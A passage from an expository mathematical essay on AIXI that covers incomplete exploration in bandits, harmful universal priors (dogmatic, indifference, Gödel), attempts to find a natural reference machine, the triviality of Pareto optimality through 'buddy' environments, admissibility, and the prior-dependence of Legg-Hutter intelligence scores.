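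| None | 0.50 | 40% | at least 0.620 | Unknown arm |
| Failure | 0.33 | 16% | at most 0.593 | Safe arm forever |
| Success, failure | 0.50 | 35% | at least 0.606 | Unknown arm |
| Success, failure, failure | 0.40 | 18% | at most 0.598 | Safe arm forever |

If the unknown arm's true success rate is 0.8, the first pull fails in 20% of runs, and the agent then abandons the better arm. In another 3.2% of runs, the agent abandons it after a success followed by two failures. So within three pulls, nearly a quarter of these agents have settled on the arm with a success rate of 0.6.

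A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. With γ = 0.99, the agent tries again after one failure but gives up after two, so it abandons an arm with a success rate of 0.8 this way in 4% of runs. The survey stresses that Brezzi and Lai's result is limited to discounted rewards, since F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that learning becomes complete when the agent does not discount. Kelly described the optimal policy under discounting as one that first gathers information, then gradually moves away from doing so, and finally chooses the same arm every time.

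Discounting causes incomplete learning only if the agent also has an action that gives no information about the alternatives. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) studies arms whose average rewards all depend on one unknown number Z. Arm i has average reward ηᵢ + uᵢZ, where the agent knows ηᵢ and uᵢ. If no uᵢ is 0, every pull of every arm gives some information about Z. The agent then learns Z whatever it does, and the optimal policy settles on the best arm with probability 1, even with discounting. If one arm has uᵢ = 0, its average reward is known and pulling it gives no information about Z, like the safe arm above. The paper proves, for normally distributed rewards, that if this arm is best for some values of Z, there is a positive probability that the agent settles on it permanently even though another arm is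 better.

Staying in Orseau's environment is an action of this kind, because it gives no information about whether exploring has begun to pay.

### Rational stopping, real loss and lock-in

Given its beliefs, the agent in the example is right to stop. After one failure, it assigns a probability of 84% to the unknown arm being worse than the safe one. With γ = 0.9, the first 50 steps account for more than 99% of the discounted reward, so an agent that pulled the unknown arm 50 times before choosing would have an initial value of only about 0.50, even though it would almost always choose well. The agent that stops early has an initial value of at least 0.62.

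*From AGI to ASI* presents this kind of restraint as a merit of AIXI, which "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. Orseau, who proved the negative result, described the behaviour in a later version of the work, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one".

Whether the agent loses anything by stopping depends on the true environment. If the unknown arm's rate is 0.8, the agent gives up 0.2 in value per step for the rest of its life, but if the rate is 0.3, it avoids losing 0.3 per step. Other policies can do better for particular rates. The bandit survey includes exact calculations for trials of two treatments with success rates of 10% and 30%, in which another rule produced more successes on average than the Bayes-optimal one. Ebtekar and Cohen are referring to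 the true environment when they write that AIXI's exploration is "prior-directed and may cease prematurely". They add that the prior also determines whether the agent avoids traps.

An agent that rationally stops exploring may lose reward as a result, but nobody else chose its policy or gains control over it. The agent stays on the safe arm because 0.6 is a good reward compared with what it expects elsewhere, and it would not stay for much less. If the safe arm's reward were only 0.05, the agent would keep trying the unknown arm for as long as that arm's expected rate was above 0.05. Even if every try failed, it would try at least 18 times before giving up. If the unknown arm's true rate is 0.8, the probability of ever giving up is then below one in a trillion. A dogmatic prior, by contrast, can keep an agent on an arm even when the reward is this low.

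These figures are for an agent that is certain it faces a bandit, and AIXI does not have that certainty. The more weight an ordinary universal prior gives to environments in which the first pull of the other arm leads to hell, the lower the reward the agent will accept rather than try that arm.

Someone who controls the rewards but not the prior can still keep the bandit agent on the safe arm by making that arm's reward high enough. If the safe arm gives a reward of 0.8, the free-information bound for a first pull of the unknown arm is 0.788, which is lower, so the agent never tries the unknown arm in any run, even if that arm's rate is 0.95.

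## Other harmful priors and the search for a natural one

A dogmatic prior makes the agent prefer one policy to all others. Leike and Hutter also constructed a universal prior that leaves the agent with no preferences, and Leike's thesis adds one that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting. All three depend on an odd choice of universal machine. One remedy would be to choose a sensible machine, but it is hard to define "sensible" without already assuming a sensible machine.

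### The indifference prior

The indifference prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. Leike and Hutter define a new machine U′ on which every program starts with a key of m bits. U′ flips each of the agent's first m actions whose key bit is 1, leaves the others alone, and passes the result to U with the rest of the program p:

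U′(key followed by p, actions) = U(p, actions XOR key)

where XOR stands for the flipping. All keys have the same length, so they all get the same weight.

When m = 1, the key is a single bit. Suppose that in the original mixture, action 0 has an expected reward of 0.2 and action 1 has an expected reward of 0.9.

| Key | Weight | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep the action) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
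| 1 (flip the action) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| New mixture | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The two actions tie, and in a longer life they tie at every step, because each step has its own key bit. Whatever the agent learns from the first reward, the second key bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The one-time pad in cryptography hides a message completely in the same way, by using a random key as long as the message. In the new mixture, every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for the first m observations and rewards. Every policy therefore has the value that acting at random had under the original prior. All policies are Bayes-optimal, and the agent's choices depend only on its rule for breaking ties.

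U′ is still universal because a key of m zeros flips nothing, so U′ can run any program for U. With more than two actions, the key moves each action some number of places around a cycle instead of flipping it.

A small change in the prior would break the tie. If the key bit 0 had a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.5, action 1 would be worth 0.557 and action 0 only 0.543, so the agent would choose correctly. Leike and Hutter note that the theorem also fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same, since U′ scrambles only the first m actions. A dogmatic prior is more robust because it gives the chosen action a definite advantage, and one machine can work for any lifetime as long as the agent expects enough reward from the policy.

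### The Gödel prior

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined a computable relative called AIXItl. It should do at least as well as any agent that keeps within a time limit t and a length limit l and whose performance has a proof of at most n symbols. As Leike describes it, AIXItl first goes through all proofs of up to n symbols in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It keeps the programs that output a lower bound on the value of their own policy with each action, provided one of these proofs shows that the bound is never too high after any history. To choose each action, it runs each of these programs for at most t steps and takes the action with the highest bound.

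Leike's Gödel prior leaves AIXItl with no program to run. Let q be a program that lists all the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. At time step k, the new machine U′ runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs a value of 2, although no value can exceed 1. Otherwise, U′ does whatever U does.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove that q never halts. It can prove that if q halts, no program's bounds are correct. If it could also prove that some program's bounds are correct, it could prove that q never halts, which it cannot. AIXItl therefore finds no verified program, however large t, l and n are. The same happens with any other formal system that cannot prove its own consistency.

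Since q never halts, U′ and U give the same output on every input, so they define the same mixture. AIXI, which does not use proofs, would act identically with either. Inspecting the agent's beliefs would not reveal the problem, which lies entirely in how the machine is written down. The problem is also easy to avoid. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and points out that a simpler approximation, which needs no proofs, approaches AIXI as its computing time grows.

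### How many bits separate a bad machine from a good one

Leike and Hutter measured how far their bad machines are from an ordinary one by the size of the compilers between them, which is the number of extra bits one machine needs to run the other's programs. The table gives their upper bounds on these sizes, along with a row that Leike added for the Gödel prior. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and c is a constant.

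| Bad machine U′ | Bits to run U′ on the good machine U | Bits to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + c | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + c | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + c | 0 |

For a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is about 6.64, so the bad machine can simulate the good one with 7 extra bits. Such a machine could read the first seven bits of each program and, if they are all zeros, run the rest on U as usual. After any of the other 127 patterns, it would also run the rest on U, but set all rewards to 0 from the agent's first departure from π. The ordinary environments would then have a total weight of 1/128, and their punishing versions 127/128.

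In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the policy. This might take many thousands of bits for an expert chess program, but it takes very few for "always go left". A machine that is dogmatic about a simple policy can therefore be close to an ordinary machine in both directions.

Making an agent indifferent takes a much longer key than making it dogmatic. Indifference for a lifetime of 1,000 steps requires a 1,000-bit key, whereas seven bits are enough to keep the agent dogmatic for as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from the policy.

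### What seven bits cost

Seven extra bits of program length add at most about ten errors to a predictor's total over an infinite run, because the bound is about 1.4 errors per bit. An agent with a dogmatic prior, however, can keep losing reward forever. In the earlier example, where its policy is worth 0.3 per step and an untried action is worth 1, it loses 700 units of reward in 1,000 steps and 700,000 in a million.

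One bit can be enough to keep the agent following π. With ε = 1/2, the originals and the twins have equal weight, and the agent follows π as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.5 from it. Additional bits lower this threshold, so with 20 bits the agent will follow a policy worth only one millionth of the maximum.

In the short run, a bad choice of universal Turing machine can hurt a predictor just as much. Leike and Hutter liken using their indifference prior to predicting a sequence whose shortest program is longer than m bits. In that case, the error bound doesn't rule out the predictor getting all of the first m predictions wrong.

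### Requiring short compilers

Hutter suggested in 2005 that a universal Turing machine (UTM) used for a universal prior should have a short compiler on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse requirement, that the reference machine should have a short compiler on the new one. This would prevent very complicated environments from being given very short programs. But they object that the added requirement "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine". If the reference machine is dogmatic, other machines dogmatic about the same policy may pass the test.

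A second problem is that the requirement needs a specific number. To exclude a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 by the number of bits needed to run the good machine on it, the limit would have to be below seven bits. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reviews attempts to agree on one programming language and reports much larger distances between reasonable languages. Leonid Levin proposed a specific language in 1977 and thought its distance from other natural choices would probably be at most a few hundred bits, or in one version perhaps several tens. John Tromp later devised a very compact language in which a universal program takes 425 bits. For ordinary programming languages, the paper suggests 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the interpreters of early home computers, which could fit into a few kilobytes.

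A limit high enough to allow two ordinary languages would therefore also allow many dogmatic machines. Limiting the compiler in the other direction, which has to describe π, excludes only the dogmatic machines whose policy is complicated. No language has become the agreed standard either. Bauwens and colleagues report that others seem never to have used Levin's language, or a version of LISP that Chaitin proposed, for any essential purpose.

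**A stricter definition of universality does not exclude harmful priors either.** The weaker definition, optimality, requires only that no other language gives descriptions shorter by more than a constant. The stricter one requires that the machine can imitate any other machine exactly after reading a suitable prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, both definitions allow the same complexity functions. The seven-bit machine above also satisfies the stricter definition, because it behaves like U after reading seven zeros.

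Bauwens and colleagues also show how easily one can tailor a machine for useful purposes, such as making the constants in theorems small, which mathematicians sometimes want. One can build, say, a hundred chosen functions into the machine and reserve a 10-bit prefix for each. Every program for the old machine still works with ten extra bits, and applying any of the chosen functions now takes only ten bits. The dogmatic machine uses the same technique, with a punishment in place of a useful function. A rule against reserved prefixes would exclude both machines, and it would need some way to recognise a reserved prefix that isn't explicit in a machine's description.

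### A random walk over machines

Markus Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by using the machines to rank one another. He starts with an ordinary machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million random bits. On U_nice, the probability that a random program outputs s is about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines U_bad, which outputs s if its program is the single bit 0 and runs the rest of the program on U_nice if the first bit is 1. On U_bad, the probability of s is at least 1/2.

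Both machines are universal, but U_bad can imitate U_nice with one bit, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. The table of compiler sizes shows a similar asymmetry for dogmatic machines with complicated policies. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general.

He turned this into a random walk that starts at any universal machine and feeds the current machine one random bit at each step. A machine that has read a bit behaves like a new machine, which may not be universal. If both values of the bit lead to a universal machine, the walk chooses between them with equal probability; if only one does, it takes that one. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, each machine would have a fixed long-run share of the visits, whatever the starting point. That share could serve as the machine's natural weight, and U_bad would get much less weight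 than U_nice.

Müller proved that there is no stationary distribution over all universal machines. His proof constructs an endless chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. M₁ reads one bit and turns into an ordinary universal machine if that bit is 0; otherwise it turns into M₂. M₂ reads two bits and turns into the ordinary machine only if both are 0, M₃ needs three zeros, and so on. Every machine in the chain is universal, because enough zeros always lead back to the ordinary one. But the probability of never getting back is

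1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has about a 29% chance of moving along the chain forever. The chance that it ever returns to M₁ is below 1, so the probability of finding the walk at any particular machine goes to zero over time. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does settle down when restricted to some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, whenever a fixed string u appears in the input, the machine restarts as one particular universal machine. That universal machine then gets a weight of at least 2^(−|u|), where |u| is the length of u. But someone has to choose both u and that machine.

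Müller's second argument is more general. Any computable one-to-one renaming of output strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s, can be applied to the outputs of all machines. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so a method based only on imitation must give them the same weights as the originals. If the set contains all universal machines, renaming maps it to itself, so each string must have the same probability as infinitely many others, which is possible only if that probability is 0. If a smaller set has a stationary distribution, the renamed set has one too and is an equally good candidate.

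Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. He proved this for the random walk and argues by analogy for other methods. The analogy is strong because any method has to decide how to encode objects as strings.

The agent's actions raise the same difficulty. If a prior favours no way of labelling them, so that its predictions stay the same under any relabelling chosen separately for each step, it cannot connect actions with their consequences and becomes the indifference prior. A useful universal prior has to favour some labellings over others, so a natural machine cannot be defined as a completely neutral one.

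### Changing the question

If no machine is natural in itself, one can choose a machine to suit the world. Leike and Hutter credit Peter Sunehag and Hutter's 2014 paper, *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, with anticipating the problem of bad machines. Sunehag and Hutter treat Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as relative to a machine. The claim that simple hypotheses tend to be true cannot hold on every machine, since a hypothesis that is short on one may be long on another. They therefore propose learning a machine on which the environment and good policies have short programs.

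This may work where the data can correct a poor initial choice, but an agent already following a dogmatic policy has no data to distinguish ordinary environments from otherwise identical ones that punish deviation from that policy.

Physics might supply a reference machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) explores this possibility and proposes several physical measures of a message's complexity, but acknowledges that much work remains to connect them with existing physical theory. Müller's renaming argument also applies here. In his example, the state of a box of gas can be written as a string in many ways, such as positions first or velocities first, and each way can give it a different complexity.

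In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the separation of software from hardware that creates the problem. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so Bennett argues that a claim about the intelligence of software alone is subjective in the way Leike and Hutter found for AIXI. He calls the separation "computational dualism", after the doctrine that mind and body are distinct substances. His alternative describes the agent as part of its environment instead of as a policy that acts on the environment through an interpreter.

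The diagnosis fits the dogmatic machine well, since that machine's interpreter contains the whole policy. But the remedy replaces AIXI with a different theory, and anyone who builds a Bayesian agent with a universal prior still has to pick a machine.

A more modest approach is to accept that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and rely only on results that do not depend on it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory, where theorists prove statements that hold for every universal machine. Many results about prediction meet this standard, including the error bounds. On-policy value convergence for AIXI does too, but the results that remain do not tell the agent what to do. When the agent's lifetime is finite, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some universal prior, so no recommendation of a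 particular action holds for all universal priors.

### Averaging over all machines

Müller wanted weights for the universal machines so that he could average over them. A simpler approach is to average over all of them with arbitrary weights and hope that the peculiarities of single machines cancel out. Young (2026) studied such averages for sequence prediction in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. His predictor starts with a hyperprior, a prior over universal machines, and updates it on a whole dataset of sequences.

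Young proved that averaging universal priors gives back exactly the same class of priors. Every average of universal priors, with positive weights that a program can approximate from below, is a universal prior. Conversely, every universal prior of the usual kind is such an average for some choice of weights. Adding non-universal machines to the average does not change the class.

The first half holds because an average of averages is again an average. For the second half, one slightly adjusts the desired prior, gives the adjusted version nearly all the weight, and spreads the rest over the other machines. With the right adjustment, the small contributions of the other machines bring the mixture to exactly the desired prior.

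The same method works for an agent. If a hyperprior gives a dogmatic machine 99% of the weight, the average is nearly as dogmatic as that machine. Young acknowledges that his predictor depends on the hyperprior just as an ordinary predictor depends on the machine. He offers the theorem as a partial answer to the search for natural machines, since it implies that if some subclass of universal machines is better for induction, that subclass cannot be one that allows arbitrary weights on all universal machines.

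### Is the universal prior arbitrary?

*From AGI to ASI* describes universal AI, the theory that includes AIXI, as the well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. A fixed endpoint would need a prior that is not arbitrary, and there is a good case that at least the choice of environment class is not. An agent that gives positive weight to every computable environment rules out nothing a program could describe, and choosing a narrower class would require a reason for what it leaves out. Preferring short programs is also a recognisable principle.

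But every dogmatic prior also gives positive weight to every computable environment, and it gives more weight to shorter programs on the universal machine that defines it. These arguments therefore justify the class of environments and the general form of the prior, but not the weights, which determine whether the agent explores.

The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) contrasts Solomonoff's proposal with what it calls the Bayesian establishment view, which holds that an inductive inference is justified only relative to a prior and that no prior is universal. The chapter compares this view to the lesson in machine learning that no learning method is best for every problem. The results on agents favour the establishment view and make the issue more pressing than it is in prediction.

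Even an agent with a natural machine would stop exploring too early in some environments, because Orseau's theorem applies to every prior over computable environments.

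## Why every policy is Pareto optimal in a rich class

Since there is no natural prior, one option is to judge policies by a standard that doesn't use the prior's weights on environments. Pareto optimality, a concept from economics, is such a standard because it compares policies in each environment separately.

Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in environment ν, measured from the first step. A policy σ dominates π in an environment class if

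V(σ, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every ν in the class, and V(σ, ν) > V(π, ν) for at least one.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. The definition depends on which environments are in the class, but not on how likely they are.

### Bayes-optimal policies are never dominated

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any environment class, as long as the prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight. The proof takes only a few lines and starts from the weighted average that defines value in the mixture:

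V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

Suppose some policy σ dominated the Bayes-optimal policy π. Then every term in the sum for σ would be at least as large as the matching term for π, and at least one would be larger. So σ would have a higher value in the mixture than π, which is impossible because π has the highest value there.

This works only if every weight is positive. If an environment has weight 0, a policy can give up reward there without lowering its value in the mixture, so another policy can dominate it even if it is Bayes-optimal.

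Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and added a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, which takes the weights into account. The necessary condition requires very little. Hutter's theorem covers every universal prior, including the dogmatic ones, so even an AIXI that walks in circles to avoid hell is Pareto optimal. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the indifference prior makes every policy Bayes-optimal and therefore, by Hutter's theorem, Pareto optimal.

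### The buddy environment

Leike and Hutter proved more generally that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. Their proof doesn't use priors or assume a finite lifetime. They suppose that a policy σ dominates a policy π, then construct an environment in which σ does worse than π.

If σ dominates π, it does strictly better in at least one environment, so the two policies must act differently at some point in that environment while reward is still available. Let h be a shortest history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions, and let k be the step at which they do so.

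For the first k − 1 steps, the new environment returns the observations and rewards recorded in h, whatever the agent does. From step k on, the reward is always 1 if the agent's action at step k is π(h), and always 0 otherwise. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy" environment because it rewards π and punishes policies that choose a different action.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, that the policies first differ at step 3, and that the rewards in h are 0.5 and 0.

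| Step | Share of the discounted total | Reward for π | Reward for σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and later | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Value | | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The rival loses 0.81. The rewards in h don't affect this loss, since both policies receive them. In general, the rival loses γ^(k−1), so it does worse than π in at least one environment of the class and cannot dominate π.

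A program for the buddy needs only the finite history h and a single action, so the buddy is computable even if π is not. The Pareto optimality theorem therefore also covers uncomputable policies. By contrast, the twins used to construct the dogmatic prior contain a program for all of π.

**Random policies.** Leike extended the theorem to policies that choose their actions at random. Now h is a shortest history after which the two policies give the actions different probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to 1, there is an action α that π takes with a higher probability than σ does. The buddy pays 1 forever from step k if the agent has taken exactly the actions in h and then takes α, and otherwise 0 forever. It should check the earlier actions as well, because random policies can arrive at step k in several ways, and an advantage for π after one sequence of actions could cancel out against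 a disadvantage after another. The rival's loss is

P(h) · (π(α | h) − σ(α | h)) · γ^(k−1)

where P(h) is the probability of taking the actions in h while the environment replays its observations and rewards. This is the same for both policies, because they agree up to that point. If P(h) is 0.5, and π takes α 70% of the time and σ takes it 60% of the time, the loss at step 3 is about 0.04. Any positive loss is enough.

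AIXI is Pareto optimal, but in a rich class of environments so is every other policy, including one that does nothing. Recent papers still list Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which counts it among the agent's "nice optimality results", and *Quantum AIXI* (2025).

### Fourteen environments are enough

The only computable environments the proof needs are the buddies, one for each combination of a finite history and an action. Leike and Hutter point out that each buddy has only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial for much smaller classes. The buddy in the table needs five states: one for each of the three steps, one for heaven and one for hell.

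Suppose an agent lives for three steps, has two actions, and observes only a reward of 0 or 1 after each action. It can face one situation at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, depending on the rewards so far. A deterministic policy picks one of the two actions in each of these seven situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such policies. Each situation has two buddies, one for each action, which makes 14 environments. In the class of just these 14 environments, all 128 policies are Pareto optimal.

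The buddies don't need heaven or hell either. A milder buddy gives a reward of 1 for π's action and 0 for any other at step k only, and afterwards gives the same reward whatever the agent does. The rival then loses (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), which is 0.081 in the example. A dogmatic prior can only hold an agent to a policy by making it expect a long loss of reward if it deviates, but a single lost reward is enough to prevent domination. So leaving out all environments with irreversible mistakes would not make Pareto optimality a useful criterion again.

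### Classes in which some policies fail the test

Some classes contain too few environments for every policy to be Pareto optimal. Suppose an agent acts only once, in environment A or B from the first example, and has a third action, waiting, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 in both.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
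| Left with probability 0.6, otherwise right | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Neither left nor right dominates waiting, because each does worse than waiting in one of the environments. But in both environments, the random policy in the last row does better than waiting.

Waiting becomes Pareto optimal if we add an environment C in which waiting gives a reward of 1 and the other actions give 0. The random policy gets nothing in C, so it no longer dominates waiting, and neither does any other policy. C is called a buddy for waiting. An agent that maximised expected reward would still never wait if it gave C a prior weight of one in a million. But Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, so a contrived environment like C counts as much as an ordinary one. For every choice, a rich class contains a contrived environment that favours it.

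The class of all two-armed bandits lies between these cases. Each arm has a fixed payout rate between 0 and 1, so no environment in the class can single out one history for special treatment. Consider an agent that pulls each arm once and, if only one of them paid, stays forever with the arm that did not. If both paid or neither did, it picks an arm at random. The opposite rule, which stays with the arm that paid, has a value that is higher by

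γ²(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the payout rates. This difference is positive unless the rates are equal, so the opposite rule dominates. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3 and γ = 0.9, it gains about 0.20.

However, a policy that always pulls the first arm is Pareto optimal even in this class. Any policy with a different value must sometimes pull the second arm after some run of results from the first. In a bandit whose first arm sometimes gives reward and whose second arm never does, this pull gives up reward and gains nothing. So for bandits, the criterion rules out at least some ways of misusing evidence, but not the failure to gather it, which is the fault that a dogmatic prior produces.

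### The same criterion in prediction

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) proves a companion result for sequence prediction. Predictors based on a Bayes mixture are Pareto optimal for the expected number of errors, for other losses that depend on the prediction and the outcome, and for both the squared distance and the relative entropy between the forecast and true probabilities. For the last two, any forecast other than the mixture's does strictly worse in at least one environment. Under the absolute distance, however, another predictor can dominate the mixture.

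In a rich class, Pareto optimality is as easy to satisfy in prediction as it is for agents, although Hutter took the result to emphasise "the distinctiveness of Bayes-mixture strategies". Suppose two deterministic predictors agree on the first bits of a sequence and then make different predictions for the next one. Some computable sequence starts with those bits and then matches the first predictor's predictions for the next thousand steps, and another does the same for the second predictor. Each predictor therefore makes fewer errors than the other on some sequence, so neither dominates.

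The same is true of probability forecasts. If the next bit has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 of being 1 in every environment in the class, a forecast of 0.6 is always closer to the true probability than a forecast of 0.9. If the class also includes an environment where the next bit is certain to be 1 and another where it is certain to be 0, moving the forecast closer to the true probability in one moves it away from the true probability in the other, so no forecast dominates any other.

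This does little harm in prediction, because the mixture also has error bounds. AIXI has no such bounds on lost reward, so its claim to optimality depended much more on criteria such as Pareto optimality.

### Admissibility and the complete class theorem

Statisticians had studied the same criterion long before, under the name *admissibility*. In Abraham Wald's decision theory, a statistician chooses a decision rule without knowing the true state of nature, and each rule has a risk, or expected loss, in each state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no larger in any state and smaller in at least one (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*). A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, a condition Wald himself introduced as a weak standard. Admissibility is the same as Pareto optimality if we replace states with environments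 and risk with 1 minus the value.

Wald's *complete class theorems* connect admissibility with priors. *On Experiments* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Strictly, each direction holds only under certain conditions.

The example with A and B shows why Bayes optimality and Pareto optimality are related. Suppose that waiting has value c in both environments and that the prior gives A weight q. Going left then has expected value 0.4 + 0.4q, and going right has 0.9 − 0.7q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 5/11, where both are about 0.58, so waiting is Bayes-optimal for some prior exactly when c is at least about 0.58. The threshold for domination is the same, because a policy that goes left with probability 7/11 and otherwise right has a value of about 0.58 in both environments. If c = 0.5, this random policy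 dominates waiting, and no prior makes waiting optimal. If c = 0.65, nothing dominates waiting, and it is Bayes-optimal for any q from 0.36 to 0.62.

Duanmu and colleagues cite a classical theorem for the finite case. If there are finitely many states and every rule is a random mixture of finitely many basic ones, then each admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every state positive weight. The class of 14 buddies meets these conditions, so each of the 128 policies must be Bayes-optimal for some such prior.

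For any given policy, it is easy to find a prior that makes it optimal. Seven of the buddies reward the policy's actions, and no policy can do better in those seven. If the prior gives them nearly all the weight, departing from the policy loses more reward in one of them than it could gain in the other seven. Leike and Hutter's result that "every policy is an AIXI" when lifetimes are finite is the same phenomenon on a larger scale. When no policy is dominated in a class and the conditions of the theorem hold, every policy is also optimal for some prior.

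The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many states. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) calls Wald's conditions quite strong. One of them is compactness, which roughly means that the set of states includes its limits. Without compactness, an admissible rule may not be Bayes-optimal for any prior, although Wald showed that under suitable conditions it is still a limit of Bayes-optimal rules.

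Orseau's theorem gives an example of this gap for agents. A policy that never stops exploring in Orseau's environment μ, with its ever longer excursions, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, as every policy is. But no universal prior makes it Bayes-optimal, because under any such prior a Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops exploring in μ. In the 2003 paper, Hutter asked under which conditions every Pareto optimal strategy can be based on a Bayes mixture. For agents with universal priors and an unlimited lifetime, some Pareto optimal strategies cannot be.

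Duanmu and colleagues restore the equivalence by allowing priors with *infinitesimal* weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that in any decision problem where random mixtures of rules are available, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, among ordinary rules, for some prior that gives every state a positive weight, whether ordinary or infinitesimal. The theorem applies to agents if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The policy that explores forever is then Bayes-optimal for such a prior. Orseau's proof relied on the agent always expecting at least w(μ)/2 from its own policy, and this bound is too small for the proof to work if w(μ) is infinitesimal.

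### No free lunch

The triviality theorem may sound like one of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation in 1997. Roughly, according to these theorems, all algorithms perform equally well on average when all possible problems have equal weight. Hutter uses a similar fact about prediction. In its simplest form, all binary sequences of length n have equal weight. Whatever bits a predictor has seen so far, the next bit is 0 in half of the sequences that are still possible and 1 in the other half, so every predictor makes n/2 errors on average.

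When every algorithm has the same average, none can dominate another, because a dominating algorithm would have a better average. Hutter therefore notes that every algorithm is Pareto optimal in search and optimisation. However, policies can all be Pareto optimal and still have different averages. In the class made up of A, B and C, going left, going right and waiting are all Pareto optimal, but their average values with equal weights are 0.40, 0.37 and 0.67.

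The averaging argument also does not extend to all computable environments. There are infinitely many of them, so equal weights cannot sum to 1, and any prior has to give some environments more weight than others. The closest counterpart for agents is the indifference prior, which works only for a finite lifetime. The triviality theorem has no such limit, because it is not about averages.

Hutter also objected to drawing a no-free-lunch conclusion from the fact that no predictor can beat the Bayes mixture on the mixture's own weighted average. Most environments are completely random, and a small loss in each of these uninteresting environments can allow excellent performance in the few that have structure. Most people would accept this tradeoff, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because even a tiny loss in one environment prevents domination. To call it an improvement, one has to choose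 weights for the environments again.

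## Why intelligence scores depend on the prior

A natural way to repair Pareto optimality is to weight the environments, so that gains in some can make up for losses in others. Hutter's stricter criterion, *balanced Pareto optimality*, does this. A policy π satisfies it if, for every other policy σ,

Σ w(ν) · (V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν)) ≥ 0

where the w(ν) are the prior weights. On average, no rival gains more against π than it loses.

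In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. According to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and distilled them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg-Hutter score of a policy is its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

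Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

This is also the formula for the value of π in the mixture, so Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). The sum in Hutter's criterion equals V(π, ξ) − V(σ, ξ), which is nonnegative for every policy σ exactly when π has the highest value in the mixture. Leike concludes that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal if and only if it has the highest Legg-Hutter score, and both conditions are equivalent to being Bayes-optimal for the chosen prior. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that this holds only if the measure uses the same universal machine as the agent.

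Changing the weights of environments A, B and C from the last section can change which policy scores higher. With equal weights, waiting scores 0.67 and going left scores 0.40. If C has a weight of 0.02 and A and B have 0.49 each, going left scores 0.59 and waiting scores 0.51.

### Which scores are possible

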